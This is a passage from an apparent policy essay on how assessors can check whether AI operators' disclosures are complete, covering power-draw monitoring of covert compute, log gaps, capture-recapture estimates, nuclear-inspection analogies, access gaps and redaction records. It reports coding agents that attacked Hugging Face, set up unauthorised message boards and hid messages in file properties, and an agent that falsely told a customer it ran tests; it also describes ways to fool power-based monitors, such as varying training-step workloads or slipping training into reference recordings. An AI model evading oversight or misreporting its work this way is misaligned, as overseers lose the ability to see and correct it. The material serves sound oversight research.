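A total can also leave out the same things as the list. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI, which had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic. But its monitors of reasoning text did not run on the hacking exercises that led to the attack on Hugging Face. An assessor who sees such a percentage should ask which kinds of activity it covers before asking how the company measured it.

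### Electricity as a check

Each calculation uses energy, so an assessor can check for hidden computation by putting an electricity meter on the cable outside the building, even if the operator controls the records of its computing time. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) works out how much hidden computation such a meter could miss.

The difficulty is that the energy needed for one operation varies with the data, the number format and the chip's settings, and the operator controls all of these. Let *D* be the number of declared operations, and let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the lowest and highest energy that one of them could plausibly need. Let Δ be the uncertainty about the energy for everything else, such as cooling, and *s* the least energy that a hidden operation could need. The energy total then limits the number of hidden operations to

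[(*r*₂ − *r*₁)*D* + Δ] / *s*.

A dishonest operator would do the declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for hidden work. Suppose the declared work is 100 units that each need between 1 and 1.3 joules, while a hidden unit needs at least 0.6. If we ignore Δ, the operator can save up to 30 joules, enough for 50 hidden units, and the meter reading would still be consistent with the declaration.

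Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips that hidden work worth up to 1.16 times the machine's capacity could go undetected if overseers had only power readings. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in the declared number format, and the hidden work might use a format that runs twice as fast. This is a cautious upper limit that combines every assumption in the cheater's favour. They also found that an adversarial schedule with matching energy use could hide at least 0.41 times the capacity.

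More access makes the meter far more useful. In the most restricted case, where the assessor can also rerun the declared work under known conditions, the limit falls to 0.059. That would still allow about three weeks of work at full capacity over a year. The calculation assumes that nobody can tamper with the meter and that the declared work took place, which the meter alone cannot confirm.

Electricity use may also reveal what kind of work the chips are doing. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls at a fairly regular pace. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that tracks this rhythm even when the pace drifts. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the method detected at least 96% of training runs in facilities whose operators claimed only to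 be answering users, if the operators did not try to hide the training.

The most effective disguise was varying the amount of work in each training step. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale experiments, training this way also took roughly two to four times as much computation to reach the same result. The power data were all simulated, so the rates in a real data centre may differ.

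A monitor of this kind may depend on recordings that the operator can influence. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a sensor on one chip's power supply, recorded the kinds of work the operator had declared, and had a program flag anything that looked different. With a complete set of recordings, the program caught all 188 test episodes in which training alternated with permitted work.

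Kimpson then made the recordings incomplete. When they left out the chip at rest, the program raised an alarm during 99.97% of the chip's idle time. A monitor like that is useless, but the assessor would notice at once. The outcome was much worse when the recordings included training. The program set its alarm threshold from 340 five-second stretches of permitted work. After Kimpson added just 18 stretches of training, the program no longer detected one form of hidden training at all, and no alarm revealed the fault.

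Assessors can test for silent failures by openly running some training and checking that the monitor reacts. This test exposed a different fault, which had reduced detection of ordinary training from 100% to 0.17%. It would not have exposed the fault from the 18 added stretches, because the program still recognised more than 99% of ordinary training and missed only the disguised kind. Assessors therefore need to control both the sensor and what the chip does while the reference recordings are made.

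### Chips at undeclared sites

A meter on a declared data centre cannot detect chips that the operator keeps elsewhere. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers how an inspector could use the US electricity grid to find them. Sixteen NVIDIA H100 chips with their cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as about 20 American households. This load would stand out immediately in an ordinary home. It would also stand out in many businesses, since most use far less power at night.

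Grid companies already find hidden users by comparing the electricity that enters part of the network with the total on customers' meters. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year in the early 2010s, at up to about 4,000 sites. The power company BC Hydro compared readings from around 9,000 devices to locate the losses and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Each site probably used about as much power as a group of 16 chips.

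An operator that pays its bills can hide more easily by placing the chips behind the meter of a much larger customer. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 US sites use enough electricity to conceal 16 chips. A former US order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. To complete a run of that size in two years, an operator would need about 131 such sites. About 2,650 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them in that time.

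The calculation is the same as for the 259 deployments, but here the inspectors sample from every place that could hide the chips, so the operator cannot exclude a place by leaving it off a list. Large projects are also easier to detect, because a larger run needs more sites. A run a tenth of the size would need only 13 sites, and finding one of them would take about 24,000 inspections a year. The US workplace safety agency conducts about 30,000 a year.

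For these figures, Parshall assumes that an inspector always recognises hidden chips on a visit, that the meters are reliable and that the operator does not generate its own power off the grid. A government could carry out these inspections and meter the power, but a small team of assessors at one company could not. They could check only purchase records, invoices and the number of chips at each known site.

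### References and gaps in the records

The disclosed records may mention things that the operator did not list. An assessor can extract every model name, account, file location and tool from the logs and compare them with the inventory. This comparison is more reliable if customers, engineers or agents wrote the records without an audit in mind, but the operator can still edit or redact them before handing them over.

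Assessors sometimes find references to a missing layer while looking for something else. The Hugging Face investigators searched the transcripts for agents that had communicated outside the main message board. A separate search for attempts to delete messages then revealed another channel, in which agents changed the descriptive properties of stored files. Agents had also requested web pages with invented names so that the software store would save those names for others to read. None of these channels would have appeared on a list of OpenAI's communication systems, because nobody there had set them up for communication.

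Numbered records allow a more systematic check. If session 4,017 follows session 4,015, the assessor can ask for 4,016. But the operator's software normally assigns the numbers, so a dishonest operator could renumber the logs, keep a second series or leave out everything after a certain point. Regularly hashing the logs would make later renumbering detectable but would not expose a second series.

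Timestamps can reveal gaps even when records are not numbered. Wijk and colleagues found that an automatic script started by an agent had sent a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. The script could run only while the agent's computing environment was active, so the transcript was probably missing its end. In another case, an agent noticed messages under its own name that it did not remember sending. A reset of its environment had erased that period from both its memory and the transcript.

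Customers' records provide a comparison that is harder for the operator to change. If sessions are numbered consecutively, the assessor could collect the numbers of *k* random sessions from these records. If the highest is *m*, a good estimate of the total is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. With 20 sessions and a highest number of 95,000, the estimate is 99,749. An operator that had handed over 60,000 logs as the complete set would then need to account for about 40,000 missing ones. The Allies used the same calculation in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from serial numbers. The method doesn't work if session numbers are random, as they are in many online services, and it doesn't cover internal sessions that no customer ever saw.

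### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Assessors can also estimate how much they have missed by comparing what different reviewers found. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from ecology, where researchers catch some fish, mark and release them, and later count how many fish in a second catch are marked. Software engineers began using the method in the early 1990s to estimate how many faults remained after an inspection of a program or its design.

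Suppose two reviewers independently list the components of a coding agent, such as models, tools, filters and data stores. The first finds 20, the second finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The first reviewer therefore found 12 of the second's 15 components, or 80%. If the first reviewer also found about 80% of all the components, the total is about 25, because 20 is 80% of 25. In general, if the reviewers find *a* and *b* components with *c* in common, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*.

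Together, the reviewers saw 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different components, so the estimate suggests that about two remain unseen. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. Its standard error is nearly two components, and the true total could easily be 23 or 28.

The estimate depends heavily on the reviewers' independence. If both tend to find the obvious components, their lists overlap too much and the estimated total is too low. In the extreme case, the operator gives both reviewers the same list of 20, they both report those 20, and the formula gives a total of 20. Specialisation causes the opposite error. If one reviewer mostly looks at data and the other at code, they might have only three components in common, and the estimate would rise to 100.

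More importantly, the method does not count components that neither reviewer could reach. If the operator runs another 30 components on a network closed to both reviewers, the estimate is still 25. An assessor can reduce this risk by giving the reviewers different routes into the system. One could work from the source code and the other from network traffic or payments to suppliers. The assessor then controls the comparison, but it still covers only components that at least one of those routes can reach.

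The Hugging Face investigators did much the same when they traced messages on the board to transcripts, since both were partial records of the same activity. They also had a separate estimate that resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. The tracing result was consistent with this estimate, which makes a large error less likely.

### Inventories that admit what they omit

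Software suppliers increasingly provide a *software bill of materials*, a list of the components in a product, including those from other suppliers. If someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, customers can check whether they are affected. The US government asked for such lists in its 2021 order on cybersecurity, and the Department of Commerce published minimum requirements later that year.

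One of those requirements deals with completeness. Components usually depend on other components, and the supplier may not know all of them. The supplier must distinguish between a component that has no further dependencies and one whose dependencies are unknown. In the requirements, the second case is called *known unknowns*. Readers should assume that any part of the list is incomplete unless the supplier states otherwise.

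AI operators could usefully adopt this rule for all nine layers. The operator of the invented coding agent might declare its list of system prompts complete, its list of internal deployments incomplete, and the sources of some training data unknown. The assessor would then know where to look first, and overseers could hold the operator responsible if a list it had declared complete turned out not to be. At present, an operator that hands over "the logs" without saying whether they are complete has made no claim that anyone could later prove false.

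The supplier still writes the inventory, so an independent check is necessary. For ordinary software, customers can scan the finished product for components and compare the results with the supplier's list. Scanners miss components they do not recognise, and they may also miss a service that the product contacts over the internet, which for a coding agent could be the model itself. A supplier also cannot declare an unknown that it has not noticed. The agents' improvised message boards would not have been on OpenAI's inventory even if the company had filled it in honestly.

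### Nuclear inspections after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had to rethink its methods when it discovered how much a country could leave out of its declarations. Before 1991, its inspectors concentrated on the material and locations that governments had declared, and Iraq's declared material had passed these checks. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much broader powers from the UN Security Council discovered Iraq's large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, where IAEA inspectors had regularly visited the declared facilities but had not examined the other buildings.

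Over the following years, the IAEA's governing board confirmed that inspectors should verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. An early test came in 1992, when North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Because radioactive materials decay at a known rate, the agency could check this claim against the declared material itself. Its chemical analysis of samples pointed to several operations over a longer period.

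In 1997 the board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gave inspectors more information to compare. Governments that accept it must also report activities such as uranium mining, research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice but sometimes with only two. They can also wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium or plutonium, and they use satellite images and other countries' export records. If one government reports selling specialised equipment that another never reported receiving, inspectors can ask about the discrepancy.

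The Protocol still has limits, because governments can decline to accept it and its inspectors can only conclude that they found no sign of undeclared activity. AI assessors also have fewer physical traces to work with. A deleted model leaves no residue in the building, although its training may show up in electricity records, invoices or staff members' memories.

AI assessors could more easily adopt the inspectors' control over where and when to look. Charnock and colleagues point out that a fixed schedule gives a company time to tidy its documents or influence its staff. They suggest random visits within an agreed period, as in nuclear and food inspections. Such visits are harder to arrange at an AI company, which may have to vet the assessors, prepare their devices and interrupt a training run. A few visits may also miss occasional activity. If an undeclared model runs on 5% of days, an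 assessor who visits on 12 random days a year has only a 46% chance of visiting on at least one of those days, though records from the other days may help.

OpenAI set the dates for the Hugging Face investigation. It said it chose 26 June as the start because a model first gained administrator access to the software store that day, but checking that claim was outside the investigators' scope. They had better evidence that the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, because Hugging Face itself reported cutting off the agents' access that day. An assessor who cannot choose the dates can at least look for someone outside the company who can confirm them.

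### What staff know and what they will sign

Employees may know about a model, a discarded log or a private complaint that would not show up in any total. Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Several described the models' tendency to create unauthorised message boards, which began before the agreed period of the investigation.

The value of interviews depends on who chooses the interviewees. Suppose ten employees know about an omission, and each has an independent 10% chance of mentioning it in an interview. If the assessor interviews all ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one will mention it. If the operator limits interviews to a list of approved staff that includes none of them, the chance falls to zero, as it did with the list of deployments. Employees also rarely decide independently to keep quiet, since they may all fear losing their jobs or have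 signed the same confidentiality agreement.

Charnock and colleagues recommend comparing what staff say with the company's formal accounts, and they warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to places that assessors cannot see. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* raises a more basic objection, that interviews and whistleblowing programmes require trust in the operator's own people. This objection is a good reason not to rely on these sources for reassurance, but it matters less when an employee reveals something missing, because the assessor can then ask for the evidence.

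A signed attestation moves the responsibility to the operator. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave the investigators were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign that this was false. Financial auditors likewise have managers confirm in writing that they have provided all relevant information, but under international auditing rules such a statement is not sufficient evidence on its own. It is useful mainly because a named person may face consequences if it proves untrue. It offers little protection against an honest mistake, and a vague claim to have shared "all relevant records" leaves the operator to decide what was relevant.

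Whistleblowers can tell an overseer what they know without waiting for an assessor to ask the right question. In Iraq, an engineer who defected in 1991 helped inspectors learn about the enrichment programme. Hussein Kamel, a former head of the weapons programmes, defected in 1995, and the government then handed over a large collection of documents it had concealed for years.

AI employees should be able to report an omission safely. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a serious danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. It also requires the larger developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who knows only that the company withheld some embarrassing logs may not be protected. Whistleblowing also requires someone to notice the problem and accept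 the personal risk of reporting it, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

### Choosing checks for the coding agent

For the invented coding agent, the best check depends on what the operator might have left out.

| Possible omission | Promising check | Who controls the comparison | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large training run | Chip time or electricity against the declared runs | Cloud provider, power company or the assessor's own meter | The chips are at an undeclared site, or the estimates are too loose |
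| An unreleased model that engineers use | References in logs and records of agents' credentials | Several departments of the operator | The model runs on a separate system, or someone removes its name |
| Customer sessions | Session numbers in customers' own records | Customers | The numbers are random |
| A data store or filter | Two reviewers with different routes into the system | The assessor | Neither route reaches it |
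| Engineers' complaints | Interviews with staff whom the assessor chooses | Employees | Nobody dares to mention them |

None of these checks covers the claim about the company's staff well, because an agent can mislead an engineer in a few seconds of computing time and leave no trace outside the company. The assessor could start from the engineers' code instead. If the company keeps a history of every change to its software, the assessor can pick changes at random and ask for the session log behind each one that an agent wrote. That history is hard to rewrite unnoticed because many engineers keep their own copies. An agent might have passed off its code as a human's, so the sample should include changes under people's names, and the assessor should ask those people whether they wrote them.

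## Measuring the gap between granted and needed access

An operator may refuse an assessor's request for the session logs behind the engineers' code changes. How much a refusal matters depends on the claim being assessed. To measure an access gap, the assessor therefore has to work out what access that claim requires, ideally before learning what the operator is willing to grant.

### From the claim to the gap

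The assessor can do this in five steps.

1. State the claim, including the versions, users and dates it covers and how many exceptions it allows.
2. List the ways in which it could be false.
3. Name the evidence that would expose each one.
4. Mark that evidence as granted, partly granted or refused.
5. Weaken the conclusion accordingly.

It is best to finish the first three steps before the operator answers any request, and to give the overseer a dated copy. Otherwise the assessor may be tempted to drop a possibility from the list once the operator has refused the evidence for it.

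The claim that the coding agent does not deceive users or company staff is too vague to test. A better version would be that from September to November 2026, the agent gave a materially false account of its work in fewer than one session in a thousand, and never did so to escape human control.

Operators sometimes also recommend starting with the claim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) matches three kinds of claim with the test setup and evidence each requires. For a claim about the most a model can do, evaluators should use the best tools and the largest budget that a capable user would have. In hacking exercises that OpenAI cites, the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget, so even that score was not an upper limit. The other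 two kinds of claim are about how models compare and how strong safeguards are. The playbook does not settle how to test claims about what a model tends to do, the kind the coding agent's operator makes.

For the second step, the assessor can look for assumptions whose failure would make the claim false. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests. These include the assumptions that the developer has thought of all the important threats, that the test tasks resemble the real danger, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. They think developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions well. The assessor's own list also depends on the assessor having thought of everything important.

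Suppose the assessor of the coding agent asks for more access and the operator refuses to go beyond its original offer of queries, system prompts and selected logs. The result might look like this:

| How the claim could be false | Evidence that would expose it | Status | What the conclusion can't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreports ordinary work to customers | A random sample of customer sessions, with the files needed to check each report | Partly granted: queries and selected logs | The rate in customers' own sessions |
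| It misleads customers only in rare situations, such as very long tasks | Sessions from those situations, raw reasoning text, queries without filters | Partly granted: ordinary queries | Situations the assessor did not test |
| A system prompt tells it to hide something | Every prompt in use | Granted, if the set is complete | Any prompt the operator did not hand over |
| The program around the model leaves something out of the report to the user | Source code, or the model's raw output beside what the user saw | Partly granted: traces in the logs | Omissions that a customer would not notice |
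| Another model or version answers some customers | Routing records and version identifiers | Refused | Any version that did not answer the assessor |
| It misleads the company's engineers | Internal session logs, the history of code changes, interviews | Refused | Everything about staff |

The table leaves out training data and rewards because the claim is about what the agent did over three months, and a good sample of sessions could settle that without them. Knowing the rewards could still help the assessor decide where to search, since deception would be more likely if the operator had rewarded reports that merely looked successful. If the operator also claimed that the next version would be honest, the rewards would probably belong in the needed scope.

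*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a "holistic review" in which outsiders trace a company's reasoning from test results to a safety conclusion and look for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. As a final step, the assessor of the coding agent can review a draft report the same way and remove any sentence that depends on evidence the assessor was refused. Like a financial auditor who disclaims an opinion, the assessor could not give a verdict on the full claim. The report could still state that the agent gave no false account in 3,000 tasks that the assessor ran from a customer account, and that the prompts the operator supplied contained no instruction to mislead.

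### Putting a number on the gap

The clean-audit formula offers a better measure of the gap than counting the lines marked "refused", which would be as poor a measure as counting layers. For each line, the assessor estimates how likely the fault is to lie there if the claim is false, and how likely the granted access is to reveal it. The assessor multiplies the two estimates for each line and adds up the products. The total replaces *cd*, the chance that the audit finds a fault if there is one. The following numbers are invented, and they assume that a false claim is false in only one of these ways.

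| Where the fault could be | Probability, if the claim is false | Chance of finding it with the granted access | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work for customers | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| Rare situations | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| System prompts | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Program around the model | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Another model or version | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Work with the company's engineers | 35% | 0% | 0% |
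| Total | 100% | | 33.5% |

If the probability of a fault was 10% beforehand, a clean audit with this access lowers it to 6.9%. If the auditor had an 80% chance of finding a fault wherever it was, a clean audit would lower it to 2.2%. The access gap accounts for the difference of 4.7 percentage points.

The assessor can use the same calculation to decide what to ask for first. If the operator opened its internal records and the chance of finding a fault there rose to 80%, a clean audit would leave a 4.1% probability of a fault. The same improvement would leave 5.7% for rare situations and 6.5% for routing records. In this example, the assessor should use most of its bargaining power to get the internal records.

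Careful assessors could easily disagree about the estimates, so they should try several. If the chance that the fault concerns the engineers were 10% instead of 35%, with the other lines rescaled to match, the result after a clean audit would be 5.6%. If it were 70%, the result would be 8.6%. The higher figures deserve particular attention after a refusal, since the operator may have set the scope to exclude a known fault.

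### Claims or staff access as the starting point

Apollo Research and GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, have proposed different ways to decide what an assessor should receive. Apollo starts from four claims about subversion, the same ones it set out to assess at OpenAI. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it argues that developers must be able to make these claims with confidence to continue developing advanced AI safely.

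Each claim then determines what evidence an assessor needs. To check whether training rewarded subversion, an assessor could examine intermediate checkpoints, training transcripts, the tasks and rewards, and the datasets of example answers. Apollo Research also wants assessors to look at how the developer responded to warning signs along the way. If a developer refuses to provide one of these items, both the developer and the overseer can see which claim the refusal weakens.

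A weakness of this design is that nobody looks for problems outside the claims. Apollo's four claims concern only subversion. All four could be true even if a coding agent falsely told a customer it had run tests. The operator may also prefer narrow claims because they require less access and are easier to defend.

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, recommend *access parity*, giving assessors the same access as employees who carry out similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. Assessors who can browse the company's systems as those employees do may find a problem that nobody had thought to look for. They also do not have to justify each request for access, which would often reveal what they suspect.

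In September 2026, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter that makes a similar demand. It calls for access equal to that of a company's highly privileged employees, except where this would expose sensitive data belonging to customers or other outsiders. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a draft EU rule would similarly let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models using every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, as well as the weights and the computers that run them.

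Parity with employees can still leave large gaps, because employees may not have the needed access either. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said that its own researchers could no longer use the prototype involved, so parity would not have let the investigators query it. An operator also decides what its risk team may see, and could restrict that team's access in order to restrict outsiders' access.

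An assessor has to find out whether the company is honest, which an internal risk team usually does not. The assessor may therefore need evidence that no employee would ask for, such as a chip manufacturer's sales figures or customers' own records of their sessions. Employees have also had years to learn which database is unreliable and which colleague to ask, so an assessor who gets the same passwords for six weeks will not find things as quickly.

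The exception for customer data would seriously hinder the assessor of the coding agent. A random sample of customer sessions is the best evidence for half of the claim, but those sessions are full of customers' source code, so the assessor could have every privilege of a senior employee and still not get the sample.

The two approaches work well together, and Apollo Research seems to agree. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for access equivalent to an employee's, arguing that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Parity is a sensible minimum for what the assessor may look at, but the claims are still needed to determine when that minimum isn't enough and what the assessor may conclude.

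### What a refusal implies

If the operator refuses to share the internal logs, the overseer has to decide whether to count the refusal as evidence against the operator. Economists have studied a similar question about sellers who know their products' quality. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, both concluded that if sellers can prove their quality at no cost and cannot lie, and buyers know this, buyers should assume the worst of any seller who stays silent.

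Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect an average of 0.5, so every seller above 0.5 would gain by disclosing. The remaining silent sellers would then average 0.25, and those above 0.25 would gain by disclosing. This continues until only the very worst sellers have nothing to gain. By the same reasoning, the coding agent's overseer would have to assume that the internal logs are as bad as they could be.

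That conclusion depends on everyone knowing that the operator could have opened the logs. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considers company managers who sometimes have nothing to disclose and cannot prove it. Investors then can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has nothing to disclose. An AI operator is in a similar position if, for example, a contract with a customer prevents it from sharing a set of logs and the overseer cannot verify this.

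Let *q* be the probability that the operator was able to disclose, and let *t* be the quality above which it chooses to. Silent operators are of two types. A share 1 − *q* of all operators could not disclose, and their average quality is 1/2. A further share *qt* could have disclosed but had a quality below *t*, and their average is *t*/2. An operator exactly at *t* must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so the average quality of all silent operators has to equal *t*:

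*t* = [(1 − *q*)/2 + *qt*²/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qt*].

Solving this for *t* gives

*t* = (√(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)) / *q*.

Overall, a share √(1 − *q*) of operators stay silent, and a share 1 − √(1 − *q*) of the silent operators are hiding something.

| Probability that disclosure was possible (*q*) | Quality that silence implies | Silent operators who could have disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 5% |
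| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

At *q* = 0.5, silence is only slightly bad news, since the average over all operators is 0.5. Even at 0.9, almost a third of the silent operators have a genuine excuse. An overseer who wants refusals to be informative should therefore try to raise *q* by removing the obstacles that give operators an excuse.

The overseer of the coding agent wants to know whether a fault exists, and can treat a refusal of access as evidence about that. Suppose that 80% of operators whose agent has a fault would refuse to share the internal logs, and 40% of operators whose agent has none. A refusal then doubles the odds of a fault, raising its probability from 10% to 18%. If the rest of the audit covers half of the places where the fault could be and catches 90% of faults in those places, a clean result lowers the probability to 11%, so the overseer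 should still be slightly more worried than before the audit.

If operators with and without faults refuse access equally often, perhaps because the whole industry keeps a certain layer closed, an overseer can't tell from a refusal whether an operator has faults. The overseer also still misses whatever the closed layer would have shown.

### Whether people are sceptical enough

These models assume that the audience works out what silence means. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this assumption in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In each round, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. By Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, senders should reveal every number except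 perhaps 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever they see nothing.

Senders mostly revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Receivers guessed too high when a sender stayed silent, so senders often benefited from hiding a low number. Senders' expectations about these guesses were accurate on average. When participants learned the true number after each round, receivers became more sceptical and senders disclosed more.

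Film companies may profit from the same mistake. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that films that distributors did not show to critics before release earned more at the American box office than films of similar quality that critics had seen early. This suggests that some moviegoers did not take the missing reviews as a warning. The finding depends on how well the researchers measured quality, but it agrees with the laboratory results.

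Overseers of AI systems are experts with more at stake than a filmgoer, and they may well be more suspicious. But the participants in the experiment learned scepticism from quick, repeated feedback, which overseers rarely get. A regulator, for example, may never find out what was in the logs that an operator refused to open.

An operator can also hide bad news by disclosing too much. In another experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, *Complex Disclosure* (2022), senders had to report their number truthfully but could make the report as complicated as they liked. They chose complicated reports more than half the time, and receivers made systematic errors in reading them. If an assessor requests 3,000 sessions and instead receives ten million unsorted log entries, they should mark the item as partly granted unless they have a practical way to search the entries.

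### Reasons to refuse, and ways around them

Model owners have good reasons to keep some things private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes two sets: what the evaluator needs from the model's owner, and what the owner wants to keep from the evaluator. Where the sets overlap, there is a *privacy problem*, and the owner is likely to refuse access.

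The owner has serious reasons for including several of the items in its set. Weights are expensive to produce, and a thief could misuse them. Details of the safeguards could help attackers bypass them. Competitors could copy the architecture and training methods. Training data may include personal information that privacy law protects. Other motives deserve less sympathy. Bucknall and colleagues note that secrecy about training data can protect a company from copyright claims, and that a company might obscure which version it is running so that it can show evaluators one version and sell another.

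Many of the good reasons for withholding information apply to the public and not to the assessor. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions. An operator who cites a trade secret should have to explain why redacting the public report would not be enough.

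When the worry is about the assessor, the operator can often reduce the risk without closing the layer. The Frontier Model Forum points out that outsiders may be unable to repeat a company's tests if these depend on infrastructure that the company can't share securely. That is a good reason not to send the infrastructure to an assessor, but a weaker reason not to let the assessor use it in the company's offices. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising assessors there, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take out of the building, and making them wait before they take a job with a competitor.

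Sometimes the assessor needs much less than the secret itself. To check whether two tests used the same version of a model, the assessor only needs an identifier that stays the same as long as the model does. Bucknall and colleagues suggest an arbitrary code, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. A hash of the weights would also stop the operator from reusing the identifier for a different model. An operator could also let the assessor check whether a particular document was in the training data without sharing the rest of the data. Bucknall and colleagues think this could help to find copyright violations, but not to search for harmful content in general, because the assessor has to know which documents to ask about.

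The assessor needs a combination of methods to check the coding agent's customer sessions. The operator could ask a random sample of customers for permission, though those who agree may differ from those who refuse. It could also let the assessor run an automated search over all sessions on the operator's computers, and release only the passages where the agent's report did not match its actions, with names and secret keys removed. The assessor would have to write the search program, or at least test it on planted cases, so that the operator is not again choosing the logs.

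Evaluators also have information to protect, because test questions that a developer sees may end up in the training data of its next model. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was one motive for testing OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, only on a "semi-private" set of questions from the reasoning test ARC-AGI, and not on the set that the test's organisers keep fully hidden. The paper calls the privacy problem *mutual* because both sides have one. The usual security measures can make the assessor's problem worse. An operator who records every file an assessor opens is well protected against theft, but also learns what the assessor suspects.

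Each workable safeguard raises *q* in Dye's model. If the only way to give an assessor access to logs is to hand them over, an operator can convincingly refuse by saying that they contain customers' code. If the assessor then offers to search the logs on the operator's computers and the operator still refuses, the overseer has much better grounds for suspicion.

### Records of requests and redactions

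An overseer can draw conclusions from a refusal only after hearing about it. Transluce has promised a record of requests from its pilot at OpenAI, including an explanation of how OpenAI's answers affected Transluce's conclusions. The record will not be available before January.

A useful record of access requests would list each request's date, the claim it relates to, the operator's answer and reason, any substitute offered, and the effect on the conclusion. Recording the claim matters because one refusal of internal logs can be worse than twenty refusals of minor documents. The date helps an overseer notice access that came too late for the assessor to use.

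Such a record can show only what the assessor asked for, and assessors who expect a refusal or hope to be invited back may not ask for everything they need. Transluce and OpenAI, for example, intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the terms, so Transluce has a reason to keep a good relationship with the company. Before negotiations begin, the assessor could list the evidence it needs, so that the overseer can later see which items it never requested.

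Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI gives it a broader right, which it calls "meta-transparency", to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. It can tell readers about problems that no single refusal would reveal, such as what it describes as OpenAI's narrow reading of the scope. Without this right, an assessor with too little access would have to choose between publishing a misleading report and publishing nothing.

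Redactions need a separate explanation because they hide from the reader evidence that the assessor has seen. In its heavily redacted study of how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR said it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. A second report from 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), states that it describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

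In that review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, but either could not use it to suppress this awkward finding or chose not to. Readers still cannot judge the hidden evidence.

An assessor who calls redactions "material" would help readers more by also stating which conclusion they affected and in which direction. If the hidden evidence made the risk look greater, a reader who sees only the public part will worry too little. Stating the direction may sometimes reveal something about an operator's trade secret, but a competitor seems unlikely to gain anything useful from knowing only that the hidden evidence made the risk look greater.

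The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety, and only for a limited time. A training method worth hiding today may be common knowledge a year later, and outside experts could then examine evidence they first had to take on trust.

### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, the forum's standard for outside evaluations, turns some of these practices into a checklist. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main conditions. Evaluators should at least be able to send the model queries they choose, and ideally have access to its internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and how the results are presented.

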